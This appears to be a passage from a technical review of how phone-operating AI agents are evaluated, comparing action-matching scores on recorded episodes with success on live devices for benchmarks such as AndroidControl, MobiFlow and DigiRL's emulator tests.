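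The steps within an episode also vary in difficulty. When the same model had only the overall goal, it recognised that a task was finished just 38.6% of the time, and it often scrolled instead. Every episode ends with that decision, so the model could get at most about 39% of episodes entirely right.

### The 2023 check against human judgment

Rawles and colleagues compared their action-matching scores with human judgments of BC-history, their best agent. A person marked an episode as successful only if every action was correct and the agent reached the goal. They judged an average of 86.5 GoogleApps episodes from each of four splits (all except the domain split). Across the splits, partial match correlated with the human success rate, and complete match was lower than that rate. The researchers concluded that action matching is a reasonable approximation of success, especially for short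 tasks.

This is weak support for a metric that many papers later used. The correlation comes from one agent on four splits, and each human-judged success rate, based on about 86 episodes, has a margin of error of up to 11 points. A correlation across splits also doesn't show that the metric ranks different agents correctly. GoogleApps episodes are much shorter than those in Web Shopping, so the check provides little evidence about the longest tasks. The human standard was also strict, since an agent that made a wrong tap failed even if it then corrected the mistake. The next section covers whether matching predicts success on a running phone.

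Rawles and colleagues also call complete match a lower bound on true success. Let S be the share of episodes that succeed without matching completely, and L the share that match completely but fail. Then

complete match = true success − S + L

so complete match is a lower bound only if S is at least as large as L. In the GoogleApps sample S was evidently larger. That is plausible, because tasks often have several valid routes. Rawles and colleagues give the example of an app's own back button, which does much the same as the phone's Back button but doesn't match it.

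But the rule doesn't guarantee that S stays larger than L. L could be a bigger problem in Web Shopping, where instructions often differ mainly in the product name, which the code never compares. S also depends on the agent. An agent trained on the recordings learns the raters' usual routes, while an agent not trained on them loses points for taking different routes that are equally good. Complete match can therefore understate the untrained agent's success by more, which favours the trained agent in a comparison. The human check shows only that complete match fell below human-judged success for one trained agent on GoogleApps.

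### AndroidControl's stricter rule

AndroidControl contains 15,283 recordings covering 14,548 distinct tasks in 833 apps. Li and colleagues gave 20 annotators general descriptions of app features and let them choose the apps and write the tasks. The annotators operated physical Pixel phones through a web page, and before each action they typed a short description of it, such as "set the hours to 6". Each recording therefore has a high-level instruction that states the goal and a low-level instruction for each step.

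The recordings also include accessibility trees, which give the exact boundaries of the elements on the screen. A tap is correct if it lands inside the element that the annotator tapped, with no extra margin. Typed text and scroll direction must also match. Li and colleagues count tapping an on-screen "Back" button as pressing Back, and tapping an app's name as opening the app. Other alternative routes count as wrong.

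The test data has four overlapping parts, three of which contain apps, tasks or app categories missing from the training data. The table gives the step accuracy, in percent, of PaLM 2S after training on all 13,604 training episodes.

| Test part | Episodes | Goal only | Goal and step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 721 | 70.8 | 83.2 |
| New apps | 631 | 58.5 | 78.5 |
| New tasks | 803 | 59.6 | 77.3 |
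| New app categories | 700 | 57.4 | 76.8 |

On unfamiliar material, the agent loses 5 to 6 points when it has step instructions and mostly has to find the right element, but 11 to 13 points when it has only the goal and must also plan. Much of what it learned about planning therefore seems specific to the apps and tasks in its training data.

Completing 95% of five-step tasks requires about 99% accuracy per step, because errors compound. From these results, Li and colleagues estimated that reaching that accuracy by adding recordings alone would take 2 million episodes for familiar kinds of task and 150 million for unfamiliar ones. The second figure is about 11,000 times the size of their training set and assumes that one small model's trend continues that far, so it is best read as a sign that more recordings alone won't solve the problem.

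Stricter matching doesn't fix bad labels. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) estimate in *AndroidControl-Curated* that about 30% of AndroidControl is ambiguous, has several valid answers or contains factual errors. They identified tasks that three strong agents had all failed, had a language model propose corrections, and had people check a sample of the corrections. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open-weight model, scored 76.5% on the corrected benchmark, about 15 points higher than on the original.

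The original labels probably lower agents' scores by less than that gain suggests. Qwen3-VL-235B was one of the three agents used to find the faulty tasks, so corrections to those tasks could raise its score but were very unlikely to lower it. Leung and colleagues did not search in the same way for wrong actions that had counted as correct. They also attribute part of the problem to the original benchmark requiring taps to match an exact point, but the AndroidControl paper describes a rule that already accepts any tap inside the right element.

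### Different meanings of "14%"

Many later papers kept the 14% from the 2023 rule but measured it differently. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 14% of the screen's width for one of its scores. *FedGUI* (2026), a benchmark that includes both Android in the Wild and AndroidControl, uses 14% of the diagonal. So does *Learning with Challenges* (2026), which also accepts any tap inside the target element. On a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels, the three versions allow the following errors.

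| 14% of | Sideways | Vertically | Area as share of screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen width | 151 pixels | 151 pixels | 3% |
| Each axis separately (2023 rule) | 151 pixels | 336 pixels | 6% |
| Screen diagonal | 368 pixels | 368 pixels | 16% |

The diagonal version accepts taps in an area almost six times as large as the width version does. With a tolerance of 368 pixels, an agent can tap several rows away from the right entry in a settings menu and still have the step scored as correct. *See, Think, Act* (2025), which studies on/off switches, calls the usual 14% threshold "overly permissive" for them. Its scoring accepts a tap inside the element's box where one is available, but still judges taps that miss the box by distance.

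*MobileRL* (2025) reverses the test by having the agent predict a box rather than a point and counting the step as correct if the recorded tap falls inside that box. This rule favors agents that draw larger boxes.

Even an exact box can be the wrong standard, because different elements sometimes do the same thing. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) tested this by clicking hundreds of points on each of many live web pages and recording what every click did. The area that produced the intended result differed from the labelled box for 17.7% of 4,970 targets on pages from Gitea, a code-hosting application, and for 31.2% of 1,224 targets on pages from Oscar, an online shop. In most of these cases, a second element had the same effect, such as a product's picture and its title both opening the product page. These are shares of targets, not of agents' clicks, so they don't measure how often box scoring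 misjudges an agent, but they suggest that the problem particularly affects shopping tasks.

### Type, grounding and step scores in 2026

Recent papers often split the step score into parts. Yu and colleagues report three numbers:

- **Type** is the share of steps on which the agent chose the right kind of action.
- **Grounding** applies only to taps and is the share that land within 14% of the screen's width of the recorded point.
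- **Step success** requires the right type and the right details: a tap inside the element's box, the same text, or the same scroll direction.

Separate scores for action type, grounding and step success help show where a model makes errors. On AndroidControl, GPT-5.6 scored 71.9% for type, 60.5% for grounding and 59.8% for step success. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 76.0%, 60.8% and 57.3%. Gemini chose the right type of action more often but completed fewer steps correctly, so it must have got the details of the action wrong more often.

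Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, tested many open-weight models with a single toolkit. Their "exact match" also requires the right action type and details. The best model on AndroidControl, UI-TARS-72B-SFT, reached 79.4% with the goal alone and 95.1% with step instructions. These scores don't establish that it is far ahead of GPT-5.6, because the two papers' numbers can't be combined, as the results for two models that appear in both papers show. The table gives the two models' step success or exact match, in percent. AITZ is the cleaned sample of Android in the Wild from the previous section.

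| Model | AndroidControl, Qu and colleagues | AndroidControl, Yu and colleagues | AITZ, Qu and colleagues | AITZ, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 72.0 | 40.4 | 60.3 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.0 | 55.6 | 52.6 | 44.5 |

GUI-Owl-7B leads by 12 points on AndroidControl in one paper and trails by 15 in the other, and the order also reverses on AITZ. A likely cause is that Qu and colleagues gave each model the prompt its developers recommend, while Yu and colleagues ran all models in one common framework. GUI-Owl was trained specifically to operate screens, so an unfamiliar format may hurt it more than it hurts a general-purpose model such as Qwen3-VL.

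A similar conflict appears in *Don't Act Blindly* (2026), which gives UI-TARS-7B a score of 45.3% on AndroidControl taps. Taps make up about 62% of the steps in that test, so the model could score at most 66% overall, even if it got every other step right. But Qu and colleagues report 78.0% for the SFT version of UI-TARS-7B.

Papers also differ in which steps they count. For the 1,543 episodes in AndroidControl's test data, the original paper counts 7,897 steps in the goal-only test, after merging each typing action with the tap before it and adding a final "finished" step. *See, Think, Act* counts 9,987, including 1,543 "complete" steps. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,444, which equals that total minus the "complete" steps. Qu and colleagues leave out steps that open an app, of which *See, Think, Act* counts 608. These choices can affect scores because some kinds of step are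 much easier than others. In *Don't Act Blindly*, agents scored 68–81% on scrolls, far above their scores on taps.

A percentage reported for AndroidControl may measure something other than accuracy. The 89.74% that Cai and colleagues report with goal-only instructions is the share of steps on which the agent's action agreed with its own stated plan, so an agent can score well by carrying out a bad plan.

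Finally, the score depends on what the agent sees of its earlier steps. Usually, the history contains the rater's actions. Qu and colleagues also tried keeping the agent's own action and reasoning in the history whenever the action matched the recording. The labels stayed the same, but average exact match over five benchmarks rose for all eight models they list, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Two papers that use the same data and matching rule can therefore differ by a point or two because of the history alone.

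## Why scores on recordings and success on live devices differ

An agent's score on recordings can be far above or well below its success rate on a running phone. Much of the difference arises because recorded evaluation accepts only the recorded action at each step and always returns the agent to the path taken by the person who recorded the task.

Accepting only the recorded action lowers the score of any agent that takes a different valid route. Returning the agent to the person's path tends to raise its partial match score and lower its complete match score, relative to what it would achieve live. It can make the remaining steps easier, as when the recording undid the agent's tap on the cart button in the headset example. *MobiFlow* (2026), a phone benchmark, describes agents that carried on as if the page had changed after an action that had no effect on it, whereas in a recording the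 page changes anyway. But a single mismatch rules out a complete match, while an agent on a live phone can notice a mistake, go back and still finish the task.

### How the score can rise while success falls

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, put both causes into one inequality. They were training agents with the matching score as the reward, so they needed to know when a higher score would mean more success on a live device. Their formula uses these quantities:

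- s is a situation, meaning the instruction, the current screen and what has happened so far.
- ã(s) is the action the person took in that situation, and A*(s) is the set of all actions that would correctly advance the task.
- M is the matching score of the agent π, which is its probability of choosing ã(s), averaged over the recorded situations.
- η̄ is its probability of choosing some other action in A*(s), averaged in the same way. These actions are valid but earn no credit.
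- H is the largest number of steps in an episode.
- C measures how far the agent's live situations differ from the recorded ones. For each step and situation, divide the probability that the agent is in that situation at that step by the situation's share of the recordings. C is the largest of these ratios.
- J is the live success rate.

The result is

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η̄)

The term in brackets is the probability that the agent chooses an invalid action in a recorded situation. Multiplying it by C gives an upper limit on the probability of an invalid action at any step of a live episode, and multiplying by H adds up the limits for all the steps. If every failed episode contains at least one invalid action, the total is also an upper limit on the failure rate.

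The inequality is too loose to convert a recorded score into a live success rate. Suppose an agent never leaves the recorded route of a nine-step task. At step 1 it is always on the first screen, which makes up only a ninth of the recorded steps, so C is already 9. The inequality then guarantees 50% success only if the agent chooses an invalid action on fewer than about 1 in 160 recorded screens. Adding up the nine error probabilities would give the same guarantee at an error rate of 1 in 18.

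The formula is more useful for showing what the matching score leaves out. M can stay the same while η̄ or C changes, and a recorded test shows neither. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision between three actions: the recorded one, another valid one and an invalid one. In the headset task, these could be pressing Enter, tapping the suggested address and clearing the address bar. The table gives the probability of each action for two agents.

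| | Recorded action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Matching score | Live success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Agent 2 has twice the matching score of agent 1 but succeeds much less often. Compared with agent 1, it is less likely to choose the valid action that wasn't recorded. Some of that probability shifts to the recorded action, but most shifts to the invalid one. The matching score reflects only the increase in recorded actions.

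The proof assumes that the recordings include every situation the agent reaches live. If the agent reaches a screen that no rater visited, C has no finite value and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof also assumes that every match is a correct action, but the 2023 matching rule accepts the wrong search text and nearby buttons, so M can include invalid actions.

Yang and colleagues also tested several versions of a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on both recorded and live tasks. The recorded tests were Mind2Web, a set of website recordings, and 398 steps from a cleaned sample of AndroidControl, for which the model was given only the goal. The live test was AndroidWorld, with 115 tasks and a limit of 20 steps.

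| Version of the model | AndroidControl steps | Mind2Web steps | AndroidWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.7 | 28.5 | 5.2 |
| Fine-tuning that emphasises actions | 44.5 | 32.0 | 13.0 |
| Same model, answering without written reasoning | 42.7 | 37.1 | 8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 55.8 | 42.7 | 25.2 |

Between the first two versions, the score on phone recordings fell by about a point, while the number of live tasks completed rose from 6 to 15. When the second version answered without reasoning, its score on web recordings rose by five points, but it completed only 10 live tasks. This second comparison resembles the three-action example, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the web recordings and the live phone tasks test different platforms, and the score on phone recordings fell along with live success.

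Large improvements tended to show up in both kinds of test. Across versions of two models saved during reinforcement learning, the correlation between AndroidControl score and AndroidWorld success was 0.76. The correlation was 0.89 for runs with a penalty for drifting from the starting model and 0.63 for runs without one. This fits the theory, because the starting model had learned to copy human routes. A model that stays close to it has less room to shift between recorded and unrecorded valid actions and is less likely to end up in unfamiliar situations. Without the penalty, performance worsened on both the test recordings and the live tasks even as the training reward for matching recorded actions kept rising.

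However, versions of a model saved during one training run resemble each other far more than agents from different laboratories do. The 0.89 is therefore good evidence for using recordings to follow a training run but weak evidence for using them to compare unrelated agents.

### Evidence in both directions

Auto-UI, the agent from *You Only Look at Screens*, matched 74.3% of the recorded actions in Android in the Wild. When Bai and colleagues ran it on live emulators, it completed 14.6% of the General tasks and 17.7% of the Web Shopping tasks.

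Much of this drop comes from counting tasks instead of steps. If Auto-UI's errors were independent, its 74% partial match score would mean matching every action in only about 7% of nine-step episodes and 2% of thirteen-step ones. Its live success rate was higher than both figures. The comparison is rough, since errors cluster in hard episodes and Bai and colleagues had simplified the shopping tasks, but it shows that an agent with that score can still have a live success rate well below 20%.

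Changes to apps and websites since the recordings probably also hurt Auto-UI, just as a new Android version had hurt BC-history. The gap between 74.3% and the 14.6% and 17.7% is a good reason not to read a partial match score as a success rate, but these figures can't show how much of it comes from valid alternatives or from the agent's own mistakes.

Live success can be higher than success on recordings when both are measured on whole tasks, which is a fairer comparison. In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on popular Chinese phone apps. They recorded 109 tasks averaging five steps each and counted a recorded task as successful only if every action matched. For the live test, they kept 86 tasks, dropping others because of problems such as automatic logins, and had GPT-4o judge each complete run.

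| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Recorded tasks fully matched | Live tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher live scores to the agent's ability, on a live phone, to return from a wrong screen and try again. Credit for valid alternative routes would also raise live scores, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

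Other differences between the tests could have raised the live scores. The 23 tasks the researchers dropped may have been harder than average, and GPT-4o may have marked some failed runs as successes. The two UItron agents also had an advantage because the live test used versions with additional reinforcement learning. UI-TARS-1.5-7B gives a cleaner comparison, and its success rate rose by almost ten points. With 86 tasks, each live score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the fact that all three agents scored higher live is more informative than the size of any one increase.

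In their 2025 survey, Sager and colleagues report a larger increase for a web agent, from a 12% success rate on recordings to 36% on live websites. Websites often offer several routes to the same page, through search, menus and links, so strict matching against a recording can reject many routes that work.

The results for Auto-UI and UItron are consistent with each other. Both agents had live success rates below their share of steps that matched the recordings, and UItron's was above its share of tasks that matched completely. Whether recordings appear to overstate or understate an agent's ability therefore depends largely on which of these two scores one compares with live success.

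### The case for recordings

Live results are noisy, which is one reason researchers keep using recordings. In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran one of their agents 16 times on a set of live desktop tasks, with no randomness in how the model chose its output. The starting conditions differed only in small details such as the system date. The agent completed about 20% of the tasks in a single run, but 38.6% at least once across the 16 runs. A one-point improvement in a live score may therefore be luck. Recordings also give a result for every step, while a live run gives only one per task.

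AgentNetBench is designed to keep the advantages of testing on recordings while accepting more than one way to complete a task. It contains 100 desktop tasks from Windows and macOS, averaging about 18 steps each. Annotators removed redundant actions and listed several valid actions for a step where they saw more than one. A click must land inside the target's box, typed text must be close to the expected text, and the agent must declare the task finished at exactly the right step.

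Wang and colleagues found that the share of steps an agent gets right on AgentNetBench has a positive power-law relation with its live success when the live step limit is 15. A power law has the form

live success = k × (step accuracy)ᵖ

with constants k and p. A relation of this kind is unsurprising, since independent steps would produce one with k = 1 and p equal to the number of steps. The table pairs the step scores with success on OSWorld-Verified, a live desktop benchmark.

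| Agent | AgentNetBench steps | OSWorld-Verified tasks, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

Scores on the recordings clearly separate the two general-purpose Qwen models from the three agents built to operate computers, but they are much less useful for predicting live success rates. A power law fitted to the five pairs of scores has an exponent of about 13 and predicts 15% for OpenAI CUA, which achieved 26.0%, and 42% for OpenCUA-32B, which achieved 29.7%. The second and third systems differ by six points in step accuracy and almost 22 points in live success, while the third and fifth differ by another six points in step accuracy but less than four in live success.

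Rankings of closely matched agents are also unreliable. OpenCUA-7B beats OpenAI CUA on the recordings but does slightly worse live. Wang and colleagues attribute their own models' high scores on recordings to training on the same kinds of task and action format. The average score can also hide differences in an important skill. OpenAI CUA recognised the end of a task 80.0% of the time and OpenCUA-7B only 44.3%, but this decision comes once per task, so among 18 steps it has little effect on the average.

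The 15-step limit also matters. Wang and colleagues expected recorded and live scores to correlate under a low limit because agents have few steps in which to correct errors. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 increased Claude 4 Sonnet's live success rate from 31.2% to 43.9%, but the rate for Qwen2.5-VL models barely changed even with 100 steps. Tests on recordings can't measure how well agents use extra steps because they score only the first choice at each step.

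AgentNetBench supports using recordings for quick checks during development, or to identify agents that are much weaker than the rest. Its recorded scores and the live success rates they were compared with both come from desktop tasks, so applying the relation between them to phones would require new evidence.

### Merging recordings into a graph

Listing several valid actions per step still leaves the agent on one fixed sequence of screens. A more thorough repair is to merge several people's recordings into a graph, in which different actions can lead to different screens. *MobiFlow* does this for 240 tasks in 20 widely used apps. The process works as follows:

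1. People carry out a task in the different direct ways that lead to the goal. A tool stores every screenshot and action, along with the positions of the elements on the screen.
2. Annotators and software give the same label to screens from which the same actions lead to the same places.
3. Each recording becomes a chain of labelled screens, linked by actions.
4. A program merges all screens with the same label. The merged screen keeps every link that any of its originals had.
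5. During a test, the program compares the agent's action with the links leaving the current screen. If one matches, the agent sees the screen at the other end of that link.
6. The agent succeeds if it reaches a screen that marks the goal.

Merging copies of the same page from different recordings produces routes that nobody recorded from start to finish. Suppose one person opens Newegg by typing its address and then types the full search, while another reaches Newegg through Google and then taps a search suggestion. Both pass through Newegg's front page. Once the program merges the two copies of that page, an agent can reach it either way and continue either way, so two recordings give four routes.

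The method is practical because few elements matter for any one task. *MobiFlow* counts an average of 55.8 interactive elements on an app screen but only 1.7 relevant to a given task. Following every element for five steps would produce about 540 million routes, while following only the relevant ones would produce about 14. Posting a comment on the social network Weibo takes around 15 steps, and seven recordings covered all the valid routes the researchers identified for that task. Collecting and checking the recordings took less than ten minutes.

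*ElderBench*, the benchmark for older adults, uses merged graphs for 119 of its 249 tasks and runs the other 130 live. The graph tasks come from five apps for payment, communication, ride-hailing, shopping and travel, and the live tasks come from 15 apps. Because the benchmark divides tasks by privacy and stability, not at random, comparing an agent's scores on the two parts would not measure the effect of testing live.

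A graph largely solves the problem of valid alternatives if the people making the recordings found them all, but it does much less to reproduce the effects of mistakes. *MobiFlow* includes only correct and relevant links in its ordinary graphs, so after a wrong action the agent may see the same screen again, a blank screen or a prompt. On a real phone, tapping the wrong product would open that product's page, and the agent would have to notice the error and go back. If the screen stays the same, the agent doesn't have to go back, and it has a clue that the action was wrong. With a limit of 50 steps, it also has plenty of chances to try something else.

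The researchers built a separate set of tasks with wrong turns that agents could take and then recover from. GPT-5 made the most progress towards the goal on these tasks, with an average completion rate of 70.0%, compared with 67.1% for GUI-Owl, a model specialised in operating screens. On the ordinary tasks, GUI-Owl led by 77.9% to 62.7%. The reversal may have other causes, since the two sets contain different tasks, but it is a reason to doubt that ordinary graphs measure recovery well. Even in the separate set, an agent can make only the mistakes that the researchers included.

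Merging recorded screens into a graph can also create routes that would fail on a real phone. Two shopping screens may look identical even though only one user has put a headset in the cart. If the labels miss this difference, an agent could skip adding the headset and still reach a stored checkout page that shows it. The researchers check the graphs by hand, which reduces this risk, but they can only compare what the recordings captured.

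The links between stored pages are also fixed so that every run is repeatable. The graph for a shopping task will keep leading to the same product pages even after the live shop has changed its layout or sold out of the product.

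## Running the General and Web Shopping tasks on live emulators

In 2024, Bai and colleagues used the instructions from two subsets of Android in the Wild, General and Web Shopping, to test agents on live emulators, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Other researchers have since used the same test to compare ways of training phone agents.

### Choosing the tasks

Bai and colleagues left out GoogleApps and Install because those tasks need an active Google account, and using accounts on many emulators at once can trigger security checks. They left out Single because they wanted multi-step tasks and regarded Single's as needing only one step. That slightly exaggerates how simple the tasks are, but some of Single's instructions would make little sense at the home screen, where every live attempt starts.

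The two remaining subsets contain about 5% of the dataset's episodes. Bai and colleagues used the General instructions unchanged. To reduce costs, they tested agents on only the first 96 instructions in the test list, with a limit of 10 steps.

Web Shopping needed more work because Amazon often asks visitors to prove that they are human, as do many shops when someone adds a product to a cart. Bai and colleagues removed Amazon and carts from the tasks, which also made the tasks easier for the judge model to evaluate. The processed Web Shopping set covers five sites, including Walmart, Costco and Newegg, and three operations: opening the site, searching it and selecting a result. It has 438 training tasks and 96 test tasks, each with a limit of 20 steps.

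The tasks have three levels of difficulty, each adding one operation. The table shows the headset task from the first section at each level, with the number of actions needed if nothing goes wrong.

| Level | Instruction | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to newegg.com | 4 |
| 2 | Go to newegg.com, search for razer kraken | 7 |
| 3 | Go to newegg.com, search for razer kraken, and select the first entry | 8 |

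Even the hardest level is much shorter than the average recorded Web Shopping episode, which has 13 actions. A live Web Shopping score therefore measures an agent's ability to find a product but doesn't test whether it can buy one.

### How DigiRL learns from its own attempts

Bai and colleagues used the live set-up for training as well as testing. Their agent, DigiRL, starts from Auto-UI, a 1.3-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate the recordings. Auto-UI attempts the training tasks, the judge model marks each attempt as a success or failure, and DigiRL first learns from these stored attempts. It then makes new attempts on many emulators in parallel and learns from those. One value model estimates how likely the agent is to complete each instruction, so that training can concentrate on attempts that went better than expected. A second value model estimates the chance of success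 at each step, and the agent learns to repeat the actions that seem to have improved it. Step-level estimates help because a successful attempt can include useless taps, and a pop-up can cause an attempt to fail even though the agent acted sensibly.

The main alternative in the paper is Filtered BC, a form of behavioural cloning in which the agent imitates every action from its successful attempts and ignores the failures.

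### The results from 2024

The table gives success rates, in percent, from the DigiRL paper's main results table. They are now a historical baseline, since GPT-4V and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old. The "numbered elements" agents saw a screenshot with a number on each detected element, so they could choose a number instead of producing coordinates. AppAgent lets a model explore an app, or watch a demonstration of it, before using it.

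| Agent | General, test tasks | Web Shopping, test tasks | General, training tasks | Web Shopping, training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, numbered elements | 13.5 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, numbered elements | 16.7 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4V with AppAgent | 17.7 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with AppAgent | 16.7 | 8.3 | 14.6 | 5.2 |
| CogAgent | 25.0 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 31.3 |
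| Auto-UI | 14.6 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Filtered BC, with live practice | 61.5 | 57.8 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| DigiRL, with live practice | 71.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 68.2 |

Each column covers 96 tasks, so one task is worth about one percentage point. GPT-4V completed 8 of the 96 shopping tasks with either method, while DigiRL completed about 65.

Filtered BC and DigiRL both started from Auto-UI. Filtered BC, which practised on live tasks and imitated the successes, gained 47 points over Auto-UI on the General tests and 40 on the shopping tests. That is about four fifths of DigiRL's gains of 57 and 50. DigiRL was more selective about what to learn from, which added roughly 10 points on each subset.

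Papers often quote one of these results without naming the subset. For example, *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) says DigiRL raised the success rate on Android in the Wild from 17.7% to 67.2%, but both numbers are for the processed shopping tasks.

### Which subset is harder

In the recordings, Web Shopping episodes are longer than General ones, but agents match a smaller share of the recorded steps in General. Neither comparison applies directly to the live test, because Bai and colleagues shortened the shopping tasks and started every attempt at the home screen.

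Live General tasks are usually short. "Search for hotels in Washington DC" takes about four actions: open the browser, tap the search field, type the query and press Enter. A level 3 shopping task takes about eight. The step limits, 10 for General and 20 for Web Shopping, roughly compensate for this difference and allow the agent at least twice as many steps as a direct route takes.

Web Shopping instructions are more explicit than General ones because they name the site, the product and the last operation. The procedure is also nearly the same each time. A General instruction like "What's a good restaurant in Las Vegas?" leaves the agent to choose an app and decide when it has found enough. This lets the agent succeed in more ways but also makes the task easier to misunderstand. *Hi-Agent* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes failures in which an agent searched the web when the task called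 for an app, or took a roundabout path through a third-party app to reach the phone's settings.

Shopping tasks depend more on the websites. In one failure that Wu and colleagues illustrate, the shop did not have the requested product, and the agent swiped through the page until it ran out of steps. In another, a page loaded slowly, and the agent, which had no wait action, used up its steps trying to reach it. Neither failure shows that the agent misunderstood the instruction. As training improved their agent, such external problems caused a larger share of its failures, because it now reached websites it had previously failed to find.

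Bai and colleagues sorted failures by whether the agent got stuck partway, failed to recover from a mistake, or reached the wrong goal. Training on live attempts most consistently reduced failures to recover. The recordings contain few examples of recovery from mistakes.

*Towards Efficient Online Tuning of VLM Agents via Counterfactual Soft Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping task in which an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck. After reaching Walmart's front page, the agent opened a "Share" page by mistake. It then kept tapping where the search field had been, although nothing there responded. It needed to press Back or Home, but it hardly ever tried either.

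Which subset is harder also depends on the agent. CogAgent completed 24 General tests and 37 shopping tests, whereas GPT-4V with AppAgent completed 17 and 8. Unlike GPT-4V, CogAgent was trained on recordings from Android in the Wild, so it may have learned the repetitive shopping procedures particularly well. This explanation is uncertain, though, because Auto-UI was also trained on the recordings and completed only slightly more shopping tests (17) than General tests (14).

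The two subsets were about equally hard for DigiRL, but General is clearly easier for Hi-Agent, a newer agent that Wu and colleagues built. Hi-Agent scores 87.9% on General and 68.8% on Web Shopping. Much of that gap comes from problems with two shopping websites that prevent the agent from working properly, which a later section covers.

### Later agents, and DigiRL tested again

Several papers from 2025 report higher scores than DigiRL's, but some also report lower scores for DigiRL than Bai and colleagues did, so the size of an improvement depends on which DigiRL score is used. The table compares the scores of four newer agents with the DigiRL score from the same paper. All scores are percentages on the test tasks.

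| New agent | New agent, General | DigiRL, General | New agent, Web Shopping | DigiRL, Web Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSo | 71.3 | 62.7 | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| VSC-RL | 72.9 | 67.7 | 59.0 | about 50 |
| VEM | 42.4 | 39.0 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| Hi-Agent | 87.9 | 71.9 | 68.8 | 67.2 |

Feng and colleagues created CoSo to make an agent's trial and error more productive. A phone agent writes its reasoning and action as text, but fewer than 10% of the tokens (words and word fragments) strongly affect which action it takes. Ordinary methods for encouraging variety affect all the tokens, which produces differently worded plans for the same tap, or text that the software cannot read as an action. CoSo estimates each token's importance by blanking it out and measuring how much the predicted action changes, then encourages variety mainly in the important tokens. In the Walmart example, the agent trained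 with CoSo tried pressing Home.

*Advancing Autonomous VLM Agents via Variational Subgoal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces VSC-RL, keeping the step limits of 10 and 20 and using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The agent gets a list of subgoals, such as opening a browser, searching for an exchange rate and viewing it, and can earn a reward for each one instead of only at the end. The paper reports that the subgoals improved performance by 50% on medium-length shopping tasks and 32% on long ones. This suggests that a single reward at the end gives too little guidance when a task has many steps.

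On General, neither CoSo nor VSC-RL clearly beats DigiRL's 71.9% from 2024. In its own paper, each scores higher than DigiRL, and that comparison is fairer if the researchers tested both agents under the same conditions. Apps and websites change, so an agent tested in 2025 may face harder tasks than one tested in 2024, even if the instructions are identical.

*VEM* (2025) shows how much other changes to the test can affect scores. It uses GPT-4o as the judge, removes duplicate tasks and allows only 10 steps on both subsets. With these changes, DigiRL's success rate on shopping was 11.4%. A level 3 task needs about eight actions, so one pop-up and one wrong tap could exhaust the limit. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the drop came from the shorter limit. The experiment was also small. Its percentages fit a test with 59 General tasks and 35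 shopping tasks, which would mean that DigiRL completed four shopping tasks and the new agent five.

*VEM* also tested the agents on recordings. DigiRL and Auto-UI both matched 83.3% of the recorded General steps, but DigiRL completed 39.0% of the live General tasks and Auto-UI 28.8%. If there were 59 tasks, the difference is only six tasks, which is weak evidence, though it fits the previous section's explanation of how live success can improve while the matching score stays the same.

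Hi-Agent improves on DigiRL by 16 points on General but by less than two on Web Shopping. Wu and colleagues report the average, 8.8 points, as its advantage, which hides how different the two results are. Their DigiRL scores are identical to the 2024 ones, including the reported spread between runs, so they appear to have copied them instead of testing DigiRL again. If the shopping sites had become harder to use by 2025, the comparison would understate Hi-Agent's advantage on Web Shopping.

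Many newer papers report results on AndroidWorld instead. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, from February 2026, reports completing 100% of AndroidWorld's tasks by dividing the work among several agents. That result cannot be compared directly with Hi-Agent's 87.9%, because AndroidWorld has different tasks and scores them by checking the phone's state.

### Separating planning from tapping

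Hi-Agent has two models, each with 3 billion parameters. At every step, a planner processes the screen and writes a short instruction, such as "Click on the Chrome icon to open the browser". An action model then outputs the icon's coordinates. Wu and colleagues trained both models on examples from a larger agent with the same structure. They checked the examples by hand and kept only 205 for General and 389 for Web Shopping.

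The two-level structure accounts for much of the improvement. The 3-billion-parameter model completed 1.6% of General tasks when used alone and without further training. Splitting the work between a planner and an action model raised this to 60.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 87.9%. Training on the same data by imitating the larger agent's examples instead gave 67.6%.

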